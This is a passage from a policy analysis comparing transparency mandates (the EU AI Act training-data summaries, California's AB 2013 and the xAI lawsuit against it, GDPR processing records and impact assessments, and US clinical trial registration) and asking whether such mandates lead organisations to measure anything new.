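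In the EU, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's AI Office issued a six-page template on 24 July 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the summary is meant to help people, including copyright holders and those whose personal data a company has used, enforce their rights. Most of the template therefore concerns where the data came from.

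| Part of the template | What the provider describes | What it has to count |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General information | Itself, the model and the types of data | Rough size of each type, as a range |
| 2.1 Public datasets | Datasets that anyone can obtain | Enough to tell which are large |
| 2.2 Private datasets | Data from licences and other third parties | Nothing |
| 2.3 Crawled and scraped data | Its collection of material from websites | Amount of content from each web domain |
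| 2.4 User data | Its use of data from its own users | Nothing |
| 2.5–2.6 Synthetic and other data | Data made by AI models, and anything else | Nothing |
| 3. Data processing | How it respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content | Nothing |

Scraped data is the hardest to count, because a provider has to list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took from them (small companies can list fewer). A company that stored the address of every page can do this with a short program, but it may never have had a reason to. If either mandate has led developers to measure something new, it is most likely this. Like AB 2013, the template leaves out error rates, the shares of different groups of people in the data, and overlap with test sets.

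### The first European summaries

The duty to publish a training data summary took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce it. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for older models. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched the web and providers' own pages for summaries and found four. They also assessed a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that resembled the template but did not mention the law.

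They found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although many large providers had released updated models since the template came out. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working out what the law required. Most of the largest companies apparently did not comply before enforcement began. Some may have published summaries since.

Blankvoort and colleagues scored the documents by dividing the template into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gave its name and, separately, its contact details. One researcher marked each check as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and a second verified the marks. The team gave more weight to important checks, ignored fields that did not apply, and combined the results into a transparency score (whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct) and a usefulness score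 (whether readers could easily find and understand it).

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% (D) | 25% (F) |

Microsoft's document had almost nothing on public datasets and omitted the questions on the sources and uses of personal data. In one field, Microsoft wrote only that it follows the relevant laws on personal information. SpeakLeash referred readers to outside papers for details of its public sources. Hugging Face left out the earlier model it had built SmolLM3 on, possibly because the deadline for older models had not yet passed. Bria AI trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little information, so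 its high scores were easier to get.

A provider could earn an A from old records alone, so the scores are weak evidence of new measurement. The count of web domains would be better evidence, but it seems to have applied to only one of the four labelled summaries, SpeakLeash's, which scored 84% for transparency on scraped data. Bria AI had no scraped data, and the scoring suggests that Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative reported no scraping of their own either. SpeakLeash may have counted domains specifically for the summary, but Blankvoort and colleagues did not investigate when or why providers produced their figures. They describe three of the providers as small organisations that emphasise data transparency, and such organisations probably had good records already.

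### What companies published in California

The largest companies did respond to AB 2013. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* describes OpenAI's disclosure as a short document that names broad categories, such as publicly available data, data from partners and users, and synthetic data. Google posted a similarly brief statement covering all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every item in the law, with some information on how it acquires and processes data. xAI published a disclosure too, although it was suing to block the law. Its disclosure also lists broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

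None of these disclosures appear to come from new measurement. Staff at OpenAI and Google could have written their companies' descriptions without opening a dataset. Anthropic tried to cover every item, so its summary should have included at least a range for the number of data points, but any company that trains a large model already tracks how much data it uses. A company may have run a new count internally and published only a vague summary, but the law gives companies little reason to run one.

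### Three fallacies about disclosure

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* attributes the weakness of these laws to three fallacies, which it calls gaps. The specification gap is between a law's goals and the information it requires. For example, an illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular drawing needs to be able to search the training data, which neither law provides for. An auditor checking whether data are representative would need a large random sample or the whole dataset. Even then, the audit might not show whether the model is biased, because developers can correct for unbalanced data during training, and balanced data do not guarantee an unbiased model. A legislature worried about biased answers would learn more by requiring tests of the model.

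The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. The paper's example is American food labelling, a common model for AI transparency. The Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994 and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped such sampling. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency, and the likely penalty, under California's Unfair Competition Law, is at most $2,500 per violation. A developer that reveals its use of copyrighted books could lose far more in a lawsuit, so it may prefer to risk the penalty. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has since requested money to monitor and enforce the law. Regulators would still struggle to verify a summary, because even experts usually cannot tell from a finished model what data it was trained on.

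The third gap, the impact gap, is between disclosure and any change in what companies do. Few consumers will read a long account of data sources, and those who do may find that every good model was trained on similar material. Companies can also comply by declaring too much. After the United States required sesame on allergen labels, more foods listed it as an ingredient, since producers were less likely to face a penalty for overreporting. Similarly, Google warns in its Californian statement that datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". Google can safely publish that sentence whatever the data contain, so it has no need to measure how much of the material is copyrighted. Companies can give this kind of answer when they only have to say whether something is present, but it would be harder to do so if they had to report a percentage.

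### Trade secrets, cost and the lawsuit

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California in 2025, before the law took effect. The complaint, which the National Law Review quotes, calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would show competitors how xAI builds its models. On this view, a list of sources is valuable even without the data, because it tells rivals what to collect. xAI also argues that consumers care about how well a product works rather than how a company trained it. In legal terms, it claims that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, takes its property without compensation and is too vague.

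The state replies that it wants only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a particular secret it would have to publish. It also argues that the information helps people compare AI systems and see where biases might come from. According to the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting the law argues that a few large companies control what the public can learn about systems that are becoming part of daily life online.

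On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which has weaker constitutional protection, and found that xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. He also rejected some of xAI's evidence that California wanted to influence its models' views (ruling excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The wording xAI quoted about "implicit and explicit biases" came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, and does not appear in the law. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November, so the duty to publish summaries remains in force. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling for xAI could undermine other transparency laws.

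The burden on developers is a weaker objection to the current mandates. Gebru and colleagues accepted that a datasheet always takes time and may expose its creator to legal risks. But a California legislative committee judged AB 2013's requirements modest, and the European summaries suggest that even small organisations can produce good ones. A large company that has kept poor records might need to do much more work to trace old data, but it would also be more likely to learn something by doing so.

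California can defend AB 2013 against trade secret claims partly because the law requires so little detail. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. A law that required error rates or a measured share of copyrighted material would be more likely to make developers measure something new, but they could more plausibly claim that the results were trade secrets.

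## Records of processing and impact assessments under the GDPR

Trade secrets are less of an obstacle when a company has to show a document only to a regulator. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, mostly works this way. Article 30 requires organisations that use personal data to keep a record of what they do with it. Article 35 requires them to assess the risks before they use personal data in a way that is likely to be high-risk. They must give either document to a regulator on request, but they do not have to publish it. This lets companies be more candid, but it makes it hard for researchers to learn what the two duties have achieved.

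### What goes into a record

*An Analysis of European Data and AI Regulations for Automotive Organizations* (2024) explains that Article 30 replaced an older system in which organisations had to tell the regulator how they processed data. A notification under the old directive covered the purpose, the types of people and data involved, the recipients, any transfers abroad and a general description of security measures. Article 30 requires all of this and adds time limits for deleting the data. A company that had always notified its regulator properly could therefore copy most of its first Article 30 record from its notifications. Many others had no notifications to copy, because countries could exempt common kinds of processing.

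The table shows what an entry might look like for an imaginary company that trains a model on 4 million messages from its customers.

| Article 30 field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The company's name and contact details, and those of its data protection officer |
| Purpose | Training a model to draft replies to customers |
| People and data | Customers and support staff; names, email addresses and the text of messages |
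| Recipients | A cloud computing provider |
| Transfers outside the EU | To the United States, under standard contract terms |
| Time limits for deletion | 24 months after the customer sent the message |
| Security measures | Encryption, restricted access, removal of names before training |

None of these fields requires a measurement. The company doesn't have to state how many messages it holds, how many of them mention an illness, or how well its software removes names. It could write the whole entry without reading a single message. The last two fields apply only "where possible", so a company that has never set a time limit for deletion has some excuse for leaving that field blank. Article 30 is a report-only duty, although a company with poor records may have to ask around before it can fill in the entry.

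### An impact assessment for the same project

Article 35 requires an impact assessment when processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Its examples include using health data on a large scale and systematically monitoring a public place, and national regulators publish lists of others. Training a model on millions of private messages could well require one. The assessment must contain at least a description of the project, a judgement of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, an assessment of the risks to the people concerned, and the measures planned to reduce them.

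The imaginary company would have to consider, for example, whether its software misses some names and whether the finished model might repeat one customer's message to another. It could call both risks "unlikely" based on an engineer's opinion. Or it could check 1,000 cleaned messages by hand. If 30 of them still contained a name, it could expect about 120,000 such messages in the full set of 4 million, and would probably want better software. The hand check would produce a new measurement, but Article 35 does not prescribe it, and the company may assess the risk without testing anything.

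Testing is also harder because the company must finish its assessment before the processing begins, but can only test whether a model repeats customers' messages after training one. It could run a small pilot, which would itself use personal data, or it could estimate the risk and revisit the estimate later. Article 35 requires a review when the risk changes, but a company that never tests the finished model may not notice a change.

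If the risk would still be high after the planned measures, the company must consult the regulator before it goes ahead. That could delay the project by months, so whoever writes the assessment has a reason to rate the remaining risk as low and to avoid any test that might contradict the rating. Matthews and Postlewaite found the same incentive to avoid measurement in their model of sellers, except that here the company fears a regulator rather than its customers.

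### What regulators and surveys found

Most of the evidence on compliance comes from the regulation's first few years. *Measuring Privacy Operations 2018* (2018) surveyed nearly 500 participants, about 80% of whom were subject to the GDPR. Most of those had produced fewer than five impact assessments since it took effect, and some had produced none. The regulation had been in effect for only months, and some companies may have had little to assess because Article 35 covers only high-risk processing. The low counts could also mean that companies were ignoring the article.

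Regulators' checks are more informative because someone outside the company judged the documents. In June 2018, the data protection authority of the German state of Lower Saxony sent a questionnaire to 50 companies. It asked about the scope of their records and how they kept them up to date, among other things, according to Clarip's *German DPA Circulates GDPR Compliance Survey*. Global Data Review's *German regulator threatens fines after GDPR audit finds "significant" shortcomings* (2019) reports that most of the companies still had work to do and that nearly one in five, or about nine, had significant shortcomings.

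LexBlog lists faults from what appears to be the same audit. Some records lacked contact details or a clear process for updates, and others omitted standard activities such as running a website or handling job applications. A company does not need to investigate to learn that it does these things. Like the dataset creators on Hugging Face who left out where their data came from, these companies had not written down what they already knew.

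The Irish Data Protection Commission also carried out a sweep of organisations' records. *New DPC Guidance*, a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, reports that many did not comply and that the regulator responded by publishing guidance on how to write a good record. This suggests that at least part of the problem was that organisations didn't know what a record should contain.

The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, ran a larger but shallower check in 2020. These institutions have a similar duty to keep records, and theirs must be public. The inspectors visited more than 65 websites to see whether each had a register in a suitable format with a plausible number of entries. They treated any register with four or fewer entries as incomplete, since even a small institution has staff and therefore handles their data. They thought it impossible to judge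 accurately from a distance whether the longer registers were comprehensive, and did not try, so an institution could have passed with a register that left out half of its databases.

### Did companies find data they did not know they had?

Supporters of record-keeping often go further and claim that compiling a record leads a company to discover data it had forgotten or never knew about. If so, Article 30 would produce new measurement despite being a report-only duty. Suppose the imaginary company's lawyers know of 40 systems that hold personal data. To compile the record, they question every department and find 15 more, including an old copy of the customer messages on a test server. The company now has an inventory it lacked before and can delete the copy.

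This must have happened in some companies, but it is much harder to say how often, because a finished record lists 55 systems without showing which ones came as a surprise. To find out, a regulator or researcher would need to see the company's earlier inventories or watch the staff compile the record.

*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, found that this problem is general. The data collected for official evaluations of the GDPR tend to concern perceptions, while evidence on how compliance works inside organisations rarely reaches policymakers. Surveys remain popular, including noyb's *Evidence-based GDPR Optimisation* (2026), which covers the workload that individual articles create and their effect on the people whose data companies hold, with separate entries for Articles 30 and 35. Such a survey can show whether professionals think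 record-keeping is worth the effort. It is weaker evidence that keeping records leads them to discover anything, since people who maintain records for a living may overrate what they learn from them.

Discovery is also more likely in some companies than in others. *Toward Regulatory Compliance* (2024) describes earlier work in which Huth and colleagues showed how a company could extend its enterprise architecture (a set of models of its business processes and computer systems) to produce an Article 30 record. A company that already keeps such models has done most of the investigation, so it mostly repackages what it has. Small app developers seldom have these models and would learn more by going through their systems. But *Toward Regulatory Compliance* proposes extracting the entries for them automatically. Such a tool saves time, but it works from what somebody has already written down,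 so it would miss the copy on the test server.

Machine-readable records of processing would be easier to check, and Ryan (2026) proposes an approach to them in *ERoPA*. If a company connected such a record to its systems, software could in principle flag a database missing from the record, much as AutoTrain recorded carbon emissions automatically. The format alone would not do this, because staff filling in the record by hand could still forget a database.

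### Whether impact assessments change anything

LexBlog lists more serious faults in impact assessments than in records. Some companies had described complex processing in half a page, and some had identified risks without planning any measures against them. Others had not documented how they decided whether they needed an assessment. That last fault matters most for measurement, because a company that decides a project is not high-risk has no further duty under Article 35, and without a written reason nobody can check whether it looked into the risk.

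In some cases, the data protection officer had carried out the assessment, although the GDPR gives that job to the company, which should ask the officer for advice. An officer working alone may be able to describe the project well enough from its plans, but usually can't test the name-removal software or tell the engineers to redesign it.

Even a long assessment may consist largely of description. CyberSec4Europe's *Student Enrolment Data Protection Impact Assessment*, a worked example for a fictional university, includes several sentences on the university's international standing, teaching methods and research. This background helps readers understand the project, but someone could write it without examining the enrolment system.

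Companies do not have to publish their assessments or routinely file them with a regulator, so researchers have no complete set from which to calculate how many become public or how many changed a project. Published assessments are a poor substitute because a company is more likely to publish one that makes it look careful. The assessments with the largest effect may be those that led a company to drop a project after an early draft, but these projects would also be hard to identify.

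An impact assessment can involve new measurement. In 2018 the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security commissioned an assessment of Microsoft Office from Privacy Company, a consultancy. The consultants examined the diagnostic data that Office sent to Microsoft and found that Microsoft was collecting data about individual users' behaviour on a large scale without documenting this publicly. Microsoft later gave customers more control over the data and agreed to new terms with the Dutch government.

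But the ministry's case was unusual, because it was assessing another organisation's product, so it had less to fear from a bad result, and it bought enough software to make Microsoft negotiate. The imaginary company would be testing its own model, and a bad result might delay a product it wanted to sell.

### Less data after the GDPR

The best evidence that the GDPR changed what companies do with data concerns the regulation as a whole. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a large global cloud computing provider covering tens of thousands of firms from 2015 to 2021. The records include each firm's monthly storage in gigabytes and its computing use in core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core running for an hour).

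They compared firms that operated only in the EU with similar firms in the same industries that operated only in the United States. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among American firms after the GDPR took effect from the change among European firms over the same period. It assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the GDPR. Two years after the GDPR took effect, European firms stored 25.7% less data and used 15.4% less computing than the comparison implied they would have without it.

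These figures are relative to American firms, so European firms did not necessarily delete a quarter of their data. If an American firm's storage had doubled from 100 to 200 gigabytes, the result would imply that a European firm that also started at 100 grew to about 149.

Demirer and colleagues estimated that the regulation would have had to raise the cost of data by 22.4% on average to produce this change, with increases of 28.1% for software firms, 20.3% for services and 15.3% for manufacturing. The estimated increase in total production costs was much smaller, at 0.62% for software firms and less for the others, because most firms spend far more on computing than on storage, and more still on staff and equipment. The cost of data rose less for larger firms, as one would expect if some compliance work is the same whatever a firm's size.

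The researchers tried to rule out some other explanations. The results were similar when they left out firms that used several cloud providers, and when they looked only at start-ups, which seldom have their own servers. They were also similar without firms that used web services, so the new rules on website cookies cannot account for the whole effect. But the study does not cover multinational companies, which include the leading AI developers.

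Demirer and colleagues also can't attribute any particular share of the change to Article 30. They list record-keeping as one of several costly duties, alongside impact assessments, data protection officers, security measures, notification of data breaches and customers' rights to have data corrected or deleted. All of these took effect on the same day and came with larger fines. The cloud provider's figures would show the same reduction in stored data whether a firm deleted an old database because it found it while compiling its record or because it feared a fine if someone stole it.

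Separating these effects would require firms that had to follow every part of the GDPR except Article 30. There can have been few such firms. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees are exempt from keeping records only for occasional processing, and almost any firm with a payroll processes personal data every month. Comparing firms below the threshold with those just above it would therefore reveal little.

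### Symbolic compliance

Some scholars would expect Article 30 to contribute very little. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination without stating exactly what employers had to do. Many wrote policies, opened equal opportunity offices and set up complaints procedures, which were visible signs of compliance whether or not they reduced discrimination. Courts then began to treat such procedures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, so employers had less reason to do more.

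The law professor Ari Waldman made a similar argument about privacy, based partly on interviews with people at technology companies. He thinks records, impact assessments and training courses easily become ends in themselves. A compliance team completes them, often with software from an outside vendor, while the engineers design products as before. The GDPR makes this easier because it is vague about what companies must achieve. Demirer and colleagues point out that its requirement for data protection by design refers to the state of the art, the cost and the risks, but doesn't name specific measures.

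The audit findings partly fit this account. An assessment that a data protection officer writes alone, or one that covers a complex system in half a page, is unlikely to have influenced the engineers. But regulators also found that many companies' records lacked basic entries. If companies kept records mainly for show, one might expect those records to be complete and well presented, but with little substance. Some of these gaps are ordinary non-compliance, which better guidance or a credible threat of fines might reduce.

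The main reply to Edelman and Waldman is that a record doesn't have to change a company's behaviour by itself, because it gives a regulator somewhere to start. Without one, an inspector who visits the imaginary company must first find out which systems it has. With the record, the inspector knows that the company's stated limit for keeping messages is 24 months, and can ask for a measurement the company avoided, the date of the oldest message in the training data. If that message is five years old, either the record is wrong or the company has broken its own rule.

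IAPP's *Dutch DPA launches ex officio GDPR compliance investigation* reports that the Dutch regulator compared its list of registered data protection officers with an official list of more than 400 public organisations to find those that had not appointed one. The regulator also began checking private companies' Article 30 records on its own initiative, hoping that other companies in the same industries would take notice.

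This reply holds only if regulators inspect and the entries are specific enough to be proved wrong. "24 months" is specific enough, unlike "appropriate security measures". The EDPS could count the entries in a register from its office, but it would have had to visit the institutions to learn what was missing. Waldman's criticism is therefore strongest where inspections are rare, because a company can then expect that nobody will compare the document with the system it describes.

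### The proposed exemption

The EU is about to reduce the number of firms that must keep records. In May 2025 the European Commission proposed an exemption for organisations with fewer than 750 employees, unless their processing is high-risk. Europalov quotes the Commission's reasoning that organisations could then concentrate on where data protection matters most. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, later agreed on a limit of 1,000 employees.

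Parliament adopted the agreed text in November 2026 as part of a package called Omnibus IV. Each of the package's four laws received between 572 and 627 votes, according to První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026). The Council still had to adopt the package formally as of 27 November, when European Parliament Research last updated its *Plenary round-up* (2026). The change to Article 30 will take effect 20 days after publication in the EU's official journal.

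Under the new wording in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026), an organisation below the limit will have to record only those activities that are likely to be high-risk in the sense of Article 35, or that are central to its business and require it to appoint a data protection officer, such as large-scale monitoring of people. The duty to assess high-risk processing remains, and Arthur Cox's *Proposed changes to the GDPR under Omnibus IV* notes that organisations that benefit from the exemption may still need to carry out an impact assessment.

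This removes the part of Article 30 most likely to lead to discoveries. A company that must list all its processing has to search every system, including those it thinks are harmless. If it must list only high-risk processing, it can start from the projects it already worries about and would have no reason to look at the test server. A company that avoids asking whether a project is high-risk may now also avoid recording it, although it would be breaking the law if the project qualified.

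The exemption could at least help researchers. Firms with 950 employees and firms with 1,050 will have almost the same duties under the GDPR except for record-keeping. If the smaller firms began to store more data than the larger ones, or took longer to notice breaches, this would be the first good evidence of what Article 30 had contributed. Many of the smaller firms may keep full records anyway, because they need to know where a customer's data are before they can delete them on request. In that case the difference would be small, and the mandate was probably not the main reason they kept records.

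## Clinical trial registration and results reporting

Researchers have no list of the impact assessments that companies began under the GDPR, so nobody can work out how many were abandoned. Clinical trials are easier to track because sponsors (the companies, universities and agencies responsible for them) have to enter many trials in a public registry before anyone knows the results. Researchers can then look up which of those trials went on to report. For some drugs, they can also compare the registry with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines.

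### What sponsors have to do

Suppose a company wants to test a blood pressure drug on 400 patients. It first registers the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine maintains. The entry describes who can take part, what treatment each group will get and which outcomes the company will measure. The primary outcome is the main measurement by which the company will judge the drug, such as the change in blood pressure after 12 weeks. Secondary outcomes might include the number of strokes. After the trial, the company adds tables showing the patients' characteristics at the start, how many finished, the results for each outcome and any adverse events.

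A 1997 law led to a clinical trial registry, which opened in 2000, but sponsors had to register only a small number of trials. In 2005 a committee of leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication. That rule had no legal force, and *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) points out that journals could still publish unregistered trials.

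The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) requires sponsors to register most trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. Phase 1 trials, which are small early studies of safety, are exempt. Sponsors must also post results on the registry, normally within a year of collecting the last measurement of the primary outcome, although they can get more time if the FDA has not yet approved the product. Fines for violations can exceed $10,000 a day.

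For years people disagreed about which trials the law covered. The Final Rule, a regulation that took effect in January 2017, set out detailed criteria. In *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (2025), Califf, Cutler and colleagues at the FDA estimate that fewer than 15% of the registered studies that started between 2017 and 2023 fall under the law.

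None of these rules requires anyone to run a trial. If a company never tests its drug on people over 80, it has no trial to register and no results to post. FDAAA therefore imposes a report-only duty, unlike the laws that require companies to test some medicines on children. But it takes effect earlier than most report-only duties, because the sponsor has to register the trial before it knows the result. A sponsor that fears a bad result can legally avoid reporting one only by not starting the trial.

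### The trials behind approved drugs

When the FDA approves a drug, it publishes its reviewers' assessments, which discuss the company's trials whether or not they went well. Zou and colleagues used these assessments to identify 142 trials of 37 drugs approved for neurological and psychiatric conditions between 2005 and 2014. Their count therefore did not depend on what companies chose to publish. They then searched the registry and the medical journals for each trial.

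| | Before FDAAA (101 trials) | After FDAAA (41 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 65 | 41 |
| Results posted on the registry | 10 | 41 |
| Positive trials published accurately | 72 of 72 | 35 of 35 |
| Non-positive trials left unpublished | 10 of 29 | 0 of 6 |
| Non-positive trials published misleadingly | 7 of 29 | 1 of 6 |

A non-positive trial is one that the FDA's reviewers judged negative or equivocal. Zou and colleagues counted an article as misleading if its conclusion differed from the reviewers'. According to one article, milnacipran, a drug for the pain condition fibromyalgia, significantly improved pain. The FDA's reviewers thought the apparent benefit came from patients' ratings of their overall condition, and found no significant effect on pain alone.

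Almost all of the change in the table is in disclosure. Companies needed evidence that their drugs worked to get approval both before and after 2007, so they would have run most of these trials without the law. The disclosure was still valuable because it let doctors learn about failures that companies had previously kept quiet.

The increase in posted results also looks larger than it was, because the registry could not accept results until 2008. Companies that finished trials before then could only have posted their results later. The disappearance of unpublished non-positive trials is more convincing evidence, but it is based on six trials. If companies had still left about one in three non-positive trials unpublished, as before, there would have been an 8% chance of finding none among six.

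Non-positive trials also fell from 29% to 15% of the total. Companies may have stopped running trials they expected to fail, which would be a form of measurement avoidance, but a difference this size could easily arise by chance in such a small sample. The sample also includes only drugs that won approval, so it leaves out the companies with the most unfavorable results to hide.

Zou and colleagues had no comparison group, and journals and campaigners were pressing for openness over the same period. *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability of clinical trials* (Marin dos Santos and Atallah, 2015) provides a rough comparison, using registered trials of five best-selling antibody drugs. Sponsors had posted results for 14% of the trials that finished before the law. Among later trials, they had posted results for 70% of those the law covered and 36% of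 those it didn't.

Posting of results therefore rose by 22 percentage points even among trials the law did not cover. The remaining gap of 35 points is a better estimate of what the legal duty added, although covered and uncovered trials also differ in other ways, such as their connection to the United States. Sponsors also published a larger share of the covered trials in journals (84% against 70%), but that difference could be due to chance. Marin dos Santos and Atallah found methodological flaws in many of the trials they examined, and a duty to post results does little to correct such flaws.

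### Compliance in other trials

Companies seeking approval are unusually likely to comply, since they have to certify to the FDA that they have met the registry's requirements. Many other sponsors want nothing from the FDA when their results are due. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, examined all 4,209 trials they could identify as due to report under the Final Rule by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of them (41%) and at any point for 2,686 (64%). The share posted on time had not improved since July 2018.

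Concealment doesn't explain the pattern of missing results very well, though some of those results may be embarrassing. Drug and device companies, which have the most money at stake, complied better than universities and hospitals. The US government had the worst record of any type of sponsor, with 31% of trials reported on time. The largest difference was between sponsors with many registered trials and those with few. After adjusting for other characteristics, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of posting results were about 17 times higher for the quarter of sponsors with the most trials than for the quarter with the fewest. Large sponsors can employ people who know how to use the registry. Califf and colleagues cite interviews in which trial staff complained most about not understanding what the law required or how to submit results.

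Compliance has since improved somewhat. A public tracker showed results for 78% of 25,691 trials in April 2025 (Malički, Nachev and colleagues, 2025, *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*). In 2026 the FDA found a lower rate, with no results for 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law.

Results also seem to arrive sooner than they used to. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* gives a median delay of 29 months for 2007 and 10 months for 2020. But recent trials that will report late are not yet counted, which makes recent delays look shorter than they are. The same problem affects *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* (Kendall, Rechberger and colleagues, 2025), a study of 255 trials on an aggressive brain cancer. It found that the share reporting within five years rose from 74%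 to 95% after the Final Rule. But the study left out trials with no results and collected its data in May 2024, so any trial in the sample that ended after May 2019 must have reported within five years. The share reporting within one year, which this affects less, rose from 10% to 17%, a change that was not statistically significant.

Trial results are reported less often without a mandate than with one, even when compliance is imperfect. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined completed trials that leading British universities had entered in the American registry. In October 2020, about 90% of these trials had no results in the registry and no legal requirement to post them. Some of the universities may have published results in journals instead.

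The FDA has rarely used its enforcement powers. It usually starts with a preliminary notice, which gives the sponsor a chance to correct the problem. A formal notice of noncompliance can follow. *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a spring 2026 article by the law firm McDermott, counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013, eight formal notices and no fines. At $10,000 a day, the fine for being a year late with one trial could in theory reach $3.65 million.

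Califf and colleagues report that the notices are very effective for the trials that receive them. If so, the main weakness is that so few trials receive them. On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, but it only asked them to comply voluntarily. In October it sent formal letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*).

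Lax enforcement also weakens the incentive to avoid testing, so the American registry may have discouraged few trials partly because the FDA has fined nobody. An AI law with prompt, heavy fines might lead developers to publish a larger share of the tests they run, but it might also deter more testing.

### Choosing the main result in advance

Even if registration leads to no new trials, it could also change what a trial's published result means, because a sponsor that has publicly named its primary outcome can't quietly replace it with a more favorable one.

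Suppose the blood pressure drug does nothing, and the company measures 10 outcomes, each with a 5% chance of appearing statistically significant by luck. If the company has committed to one of them, it has a 5% chance of a false success. If it can look at all 10 and then announce which one was the main outcome, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. (This assumes the outcomes are independent. The chance is lower if they tend to move together, as blood pressure and strokes do.)

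The company takes the same 10 measurements whether or not it commits in advance to which one will be its headline result. Committing in advance makes that result more trustworthy. AI developers who report only the dataset on which a model scored best are also choosing their headline result after seeing the scores.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) presents the best-known evidence that registration matters in this way. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of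 the earlier ones.

Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other outcome related to heart disease. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that if researchers had been free to promote those outcomes, the share of successes might have looked much as it did before 2000. It is also suggestive that 7 of the 30 early articles did not identify a primary outcome, while every later article did.

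Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. About 60% of the trials in each group tested the treatment against a placebo, so the later trials did not face tougher comparisons. Journals' preference for positive results is an unlikely cause, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. The FDA had already approved all of the treatments, which counts against the possibility that drug companies had run out of good ideas. Kaplan and Irvin take two other explanations more seriously. Routine care for heart patients had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the NHLBI had become more closely involved in designing and running trials.

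A further difficulty is that Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its researchers had registered it at any time before publication, even years after it began. In their list, funding for 18 of the 25 later trials started before the registry opened in 2000. Two of the 25 came out that same year, so their researchers could have registered them at most months before publication, probably after collecting most of the data.

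Only 1 of those 18 trials found a benefit, as did 1 of the 7 that started later, so positive results had become rare even among trials planned before researchers could register them. Registering partway through might still have stopped researchers from changing the primary outcome when they wrote up the results. But a detailed internal plan from the 1990s, or closer supervision by the NHLBI, could have done the same without a public registry.

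Registered trials can also succeed often. *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases be Improved?* examined large heart trials on ClinicalTrials.gov and found that 30 of 55 industry-funded trials (55%) met their main objective, compared with 7 of 28 others (25%). The industry figure is close to the one Kaplan and Irvin found before registration. The comparison is imperfect because some of these trials only had to show that a treatment was no worse than the alternative, which is easier than showing that it is better. Still, success appears to depend heavily on who runs a trial and what they choose to test. Registration may well explain part of the decline in the success rate of the NHLBI's trials, but these 55 trials cannot show how much.

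### Switched outcomes

Sponsors can still switch outcomes after registering, hoping that nobody will compare the article with the registry. But the registry keeps every version of an entry, with dates, so readers can see what the primary outcome was when the trial began and when the sponsor changed it. AI regulators have no comparable public record of what developers planned to test.

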